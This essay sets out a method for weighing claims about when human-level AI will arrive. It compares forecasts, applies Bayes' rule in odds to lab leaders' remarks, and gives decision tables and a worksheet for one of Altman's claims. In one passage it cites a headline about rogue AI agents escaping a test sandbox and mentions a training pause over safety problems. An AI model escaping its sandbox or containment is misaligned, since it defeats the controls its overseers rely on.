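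The model gave this result less than a 4% chance, which suggests that something in the model is wrong. Discarding the runs that disagree with the result fits the model to the new evidence but doesn't identify the fault, and the forecasters say they reached no strong conclusion about where it is. They also published quickly and warn of possible errors. The low end of METR's own range for the total acceleration was 1.3. If the total were that low and AI caused the same share of the increase, its contribution would be about 1.2 rather than 1.7, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

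News reports are a poor source for the AI Futures Project's views. On 12 October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented a revision from January as news. By then the group had moved its dates earlier twice. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

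Voss also gives 2027 as Kokotajlo's original median. In a note added later to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The group had tried to correct such misunderstandings in January, nine months before Voss's article, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

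### Does agreement between methods count as confirmation?

Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, forecasting sites and compute models had all moved towards earlier dates, and argued that this agreement between independent methods makes the evidence stronger. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* had found the same shift in five groups of experts, but judged none of their forecasts especially reliable.

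The methods are not fully independent. METR's model and the AI Futures Project's both use METR's measurements, and forecasters on Metaculus can read both models. The people involved also overlap. Kokotajlo partly defers to Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt when setting some of his inputs. RAND's reviewers thank Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra for feedback and cite the 80,000 Hours review as evidence of the shift. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models wrote the first drafts of the RAND text, though people directed the work and checked the facts.

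A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth this many independent forecasts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasts, and a hundred provide only as much as 1.25. The 0.8 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real correlation, but adding more forecasts of the same kind helps very little.

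Kokotajlo was struck that the August update's three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave nearly the same answer. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting his speed-up inputs.

Even so, a shared shift can be justified. If everyone changed their forecasts because models improved faster than expected, they were responding to real evidence, although it should count once rather than three times. The researchers surveyed in 2023 could not have seen METR's time horizons, which first appeared in 2025, so their shift, at least, had a different cause. Their forecasts share the least evidence with the others, and they also gave much later dates than the compute models do now.

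Sharing a model doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a deeper disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree more about what benchmark scores indicate about progress towards AGI than about how fast the scores will rise, so more benchmark results won't settle the dispute.

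### Researchers, forecasters or insiders?

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated its speed, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Advances the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. That range is useful for interpreting a lab leader's claim about the next year, and the comparison supports giving insiders more weight than outsiders on what the next models will do.

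The result is much weaker evidence about AGI. Progress was unusually fast in those 18 months, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have scored well. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result supports his own position, though he lists his errors. A six-month prediction taking up to three times as long as expected is also little help in judging a prediction for 2030, which may depend on obstacles that nobody has met yet.

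Forecasts are easiest to compare when they predict the same thing. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", its term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term more precisely and puts the chance at about 6%. Different definitions can't explain that gap, and the outcome will be known within months.

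For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the labs. Lab researchers see newer models, but they are also a self-selected group, and working at a lab may change their judgment. Twenty of the 25 still named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so the academics' scepticism did not mean they dismissed the risk.

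I would trust insiders most on what AI will be able to do a year from now. On AGI, I would most trust independent forecasters who publish their inputs, because readers can at least find and dispute the number that most affects the result. Their independence is limited, though, because the November forecast relies heavily on METR's redacted study of Anthropic. Surveys are the best guide to how widely researchers disagree, but they don't reliably predict when AGI will arrive.

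The table compares each target with AGI in this sense: AI that matches people across most or all mental tasks.

| Source | When | Method and people | Target | Result | Compared with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Survey of 2,778 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Harder; includes physical work |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Same survey; 774 answered | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Harder; includes physical work |
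| Hassabis | March 2025 | Lab leader's statement | AGI | About 2030 to 2035 | Similar |
| Metaculus, as reported by Sarma and colleagues | 2025 | Open forecasting site | Fixed tests, some with a robot | About 2030 | Narrower, but can include physical work |
| Amodei | By September 2025 | Lab leader's statement, second-hand | Better than people "in almost everything" | By 2027 | Harder |
| METR | February 2026 | Model with eight parameters | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | Narrower |
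| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Panel of experts and superforecasters | AI's impact on society by 2040 | Higher than nine months earlier | A different question |
| Altman | August 2026 | Lab leader's statement | OpenAI declares AGI internally | By the end of 2026 | Depends on OpenAI |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Models and judgment, assuming no slowdown | AI researchers better than the best human team | Probably in 2027 | Narrower, but at a higher level |
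| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Same forecast | Better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Harder |

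## Decide how far to change your mind

Surveys and independent forecasts can supply a starting probability for a claim about human-level AI. A lab leader's new remark should then move that probability according to how much more likely the leader was to make the remark if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines that comparison with the starting probability to give a new probability.

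### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

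The numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will meet a stated definition of AGI by a stated date. A lab leader then says on a podcast that she is confident one will. Suppose she had a 90% chance of saying so if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, since optimism helps her company either way. Her statement is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%.

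Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 situations like this one, the claim is true in 20 and false in 80. The leader makes the remark in 18 of the 20 true cases and 48 of the 80 false ones, or 66 in all. The claim is true in 18 of those 66 cases, which is 27%.

Instead of making a podcast remark, the company might tell investors in a securities filing, where it is liable for falsehoods, that one of its models already does most of its office work. If the company had a 50% chance of saying this when the claim is true and a 10% chance when it is false, the ratio is 5 and the probability that the claim is true rises from 20% to about 56%.

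An admission against the speaker's interest can also count against a claim. In the TIME interview that contained his AGI estimate, Altman conceded that on the first stage of training "we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026). He had no obvious reason to invent this, and it is somewhat more likely if AGI is further away. If the chance of such an admission is 35% when AGI is close and 50% when it is further away, the ratio is 0.7, and a 20% belief that AGI is close falls to about 15%. OpenAI had also paused training on the model meant to be its biggest leap so far, after researchers noticed safety problems. That is harder to interpret, because a pause delays the model but dangerous behaviour may be a sign of ability, so the ratio should be near 1.

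### Estimating the ratio from a speaker's record

The hardest number to estimate is the chance that the leader would have made the remark anyway, and her earlier remarks are the best guide to it. Altman has several times spoken as if AI had already passed a threshold. Windows Central reports that he suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by". He is unlikely to have been right both times when he said in July 2026 that we are in the singularity but in December placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

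Altman doesn't always talk this way. In January 2025 he tried to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). That August, after GPT-5 had disappointed many people, he backed away from the term "AGI" (Fortune, 2025). If he made the same optimistic remark whatever the facts, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and readers could ignore it. Since he sometimes lowers expectations, his optimism carries a little information.

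An optimist's caution is stronger evidence than her optimism. The leader in the example keeps quiet in 10% of cases where the claim is true and 40% of cases where it is false, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and would lower the probability of the claim from 20% to about 6%.

### When three leaders say the same thing

If three leaders make the podcast remark, their statements are not independent evidence, because they follow the same research and all gain if people believe AGI is near. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 three times, which gives about 46%, would be correct only if they had reached their views separately. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors.

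Suppose that 80% of the time the second and third leaders repeat the first, and otherwise they judge independently, at the original rates. Once the first has spoken, each of the others has a 98% chance of agreeing if the claim is true and a 92% chance if it is false, so each extra remark has a ratio of only about 1.07. All three remarks together raise the probability from 20% to 30%, three points more than the first did alone.

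Disagreement would be much more informative. The second leader has a 2% chance of disagreeing if the claim is true and an 8% chance if it is false, so disagreement would lower the probability that the claim is true from 27% to about 9%.

### Which assumption matters most

| Starting probability | Chance of the remark if true | Chance of the remark if false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
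| 5% | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| 40% | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% | 60% | 23% |
| 20% | 100% | 60% | 29% |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 20% |

Over these ranges, the starting probability affects the final probability most, followed by the chance that the leader would have made the remark even if the claim were false. The chance that she would have made it if the claim were true hardly matters, since even setting it to 100% gives a final probability of only 29%. So pointing out that an executive who had seen AGI coming would say so adds little.

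The starting probability must also predate the leader's remark. If a forecaster raised her estimate because of the remark, anyone who starts from that estimate and then applies the ratio counts the remark twice.

### Are the numbers just invented?

Nobody has measured the 60%, and a critic can fairly say the arithmetic makes a guess look scientific. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions and forecasts of economic impact as the least robust kind of signal. They advise planners to prepare for a range of plausible scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities.

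But a verdict in words depends on the same guesses and leaves them unstated. Suppose someone says that the podcast remark raised their probability for the claim from 20% to 50%. That requires a ratio of 4, meaning the remark was four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the leader had a 90% chance of speaking up when the claim is true, she must have had about a 23% chance when it is false. Anyone who has read her old interviews can dispute that figure. Two people who disagree can also find out whether they differ about the speaker or about the probability they started with.

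The critic is right about false precision. The results in the table range from 7% to 50%, so a fair summary of the example is "probably somewhere between a tenth and a half". Narrowing the range is worthwhile only if different values within it would lead to different decisions.

### Write down what you expect to see

People can fit almost any later event to a belief they already hold, so it helps to write down in advance what should happen within 6, 12 and 24 months if a claim is right. A useful sign is much more likely to appear if the claim is right than if it is wrong. METR's time horizon fails this test for Altman's claim, because if the present trend continues, the horizon will reach about 270 hours by November 2027 whether or not OpenAI had human-level AI at the end of 2026.

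A sign is also weak if the speaker judges it, as OpenAI did with its AI research intern.

OpenAI already has a more suitable test, GDPval, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out that OpenAI left it out of Astra's launch announcement and system card. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, and a high score wouldn't prove that it was an AGI, because the tasks are much shorter than whole jobs. But a company that believed it had human-level AI would have a strong reason to publish a high score.

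The signs below apply to the testable version of Altman's claim, that an internal OpenAI model will beat experienced professionals at most paid work by the end of 2026. The chances are again illustrative.

| Deadline | Sign | Chance if right | Chance if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 (6 months) | OpenAI publishes results for this model on a broad test of paid work, and the model beats professionals on most tasks | 60% | 25% |
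| December 2027 (12 months) | Outside testers give the same model a random sample of paid work, and it beats professionals on more than half | 75% | 15% |
| December 2028 (24 months) | Many firms have handed whole desk jobs to AI, and official statistics show a jump in output per worker | 50% | 20% |

The 12-month sign must be about the model that existed in December 2026, because a newer model might pass by late 2027 even if Altman's date was a year too early. The 24-month sign is weaker because firms may take years to adopt a system that can already do the work. OpenAI may also withhold the model for safety reasons, so the first two signs require tests but not a public release.

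For someone who starts at 27%, the 12-month sign would raise the probability to about 65% if it appeared and lower it to about 10% if it didn't. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two results average exactly 27%, because under Bayes' rule the average always equals the starting probability. So someone who expects to be more convinced a year from now should already be more convinced.

Sarma and colleagues want concrete events to trigger a reassessment, but they caution against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also disagree about what a milestone means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. Avoiding fixed responses is good advice for governments, but it makes each milestone easy to explain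 away. A reader can guard against that by promising to redo the calculation when a sign appears, without promising any particular action.

They also think yearly reviews would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and one entry in their own table of indicators was out of date within months. In early 2026, the table described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September, Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier.

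### Belief and action

A claim with a 20% chance of being true is probably false, but it can still justify preparing. Suppose an accountancy firm that did nothing to prepare would lose 100 units of money if human-level AI arrived. Modest preparation, such as training staff to use AI and keeping debts low, would cost 2 units and cut the loss to 40. Selling the business now would avoid the loss entirely but cost 30 units in forgone profit.

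| Choice | Cost if human-level AI arrives | Cost if it does not | Average at a 10% chance | Average at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Prepare modestly | 42 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Sell the business | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Modest preparation beats doing nothing once the chance exceeds about 3%. Selling becomes the cheapest choice only above 70%. Two partners who put the chance at 10% and 20% can therefore agree on what to do without settling their disagreement about AI.

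False alarms are harmful when they prompt actions that are expensive and hard to reverse. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, the present shortage would be worse. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research in ways that nobody can measure.

The table also has a weakness that they identify in arguments of this kind. If the possible loss is large enough, almost any precaution looks worthwhile. With a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, selling the business would beat doing nothing at a chance of just 0.3%. Their solution is to favour steps that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems. Beyond that, they match the timing of each policy to a different kind of evidence:

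- Security measures should respond to what models can demonstrably do, even before release, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research should continue whatever the timeline.
- Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to set up the programmes beforehand, because that takes years.

### A worksheet, filled in for Altman's claim of August 2026

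The second row records a change made in press coverage. AInauten's *OpenAI Plans to Release Astra AGI System by the End Of 2026*, a summary of a Geeky Gadgets article, presented an estimate about an internal system as a plan to release one. The probabilities in step 10 are illustrative.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Original words | Interview with Heath for TIME, 26 August 2026: an estimate that OpenAI will declare AGI achieved internally by December |
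| 2. Press changes | AInauten: OpenAI plans to "release" an AGI system, with Astra at the centre |
| 3. Testable version | By 31 December 2026, one internal model outperforms experienced professionals on more than half of a random sample of paid work, as judged by outside testers |
| 4. Test scores | No broad test of the internal model; none of six public models met Epoch's staff standard on any task |
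| 5. Trend | Time horizons in software double about every 3.6 months; most paid work lacks a comparable measure |
| 6. Interests and access | Altman sees unreleased models, but OpenAI judges the result and, as Tech Trenches notes, has confidentially submitted papers for a share listing |
| 7. Long record | Early dates have failed since the 1950s; the simplest base rate gives 6.6% for five years |
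| 8. Recent record | Altman's 2025 forecast about agents was partly right; advances that leaders expected in six months generally took 6 to 18 |
| 9. Other forecasts | Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% to a higher standard before 2028 |
| 10. Change of mind | Start at 10%. Altman's estimate (90% likely if true, 75% if false) gives 12%. "We fell behind" (ratio 0.7) gives 8.5%. Mark Chen's "80% of the way" adds nothing, because he works at the same company and sees the same models. Starting at 5% or 20% would give 4% or 17% |
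| Signs to check | The three dated signs above |
| Action now | Cheap preparation that is useful in any case; nothing drastic on the strength of this claim |

The next piece of evidence will be whether OpenAI declares AGI by 31 December. The probability that it does might be 60% if the testable version is true and 20% if it is false. A declaration would then raise the probability that the testable version is true from 8.5% to about 22%, and the absence of one would lower it to about 4%.
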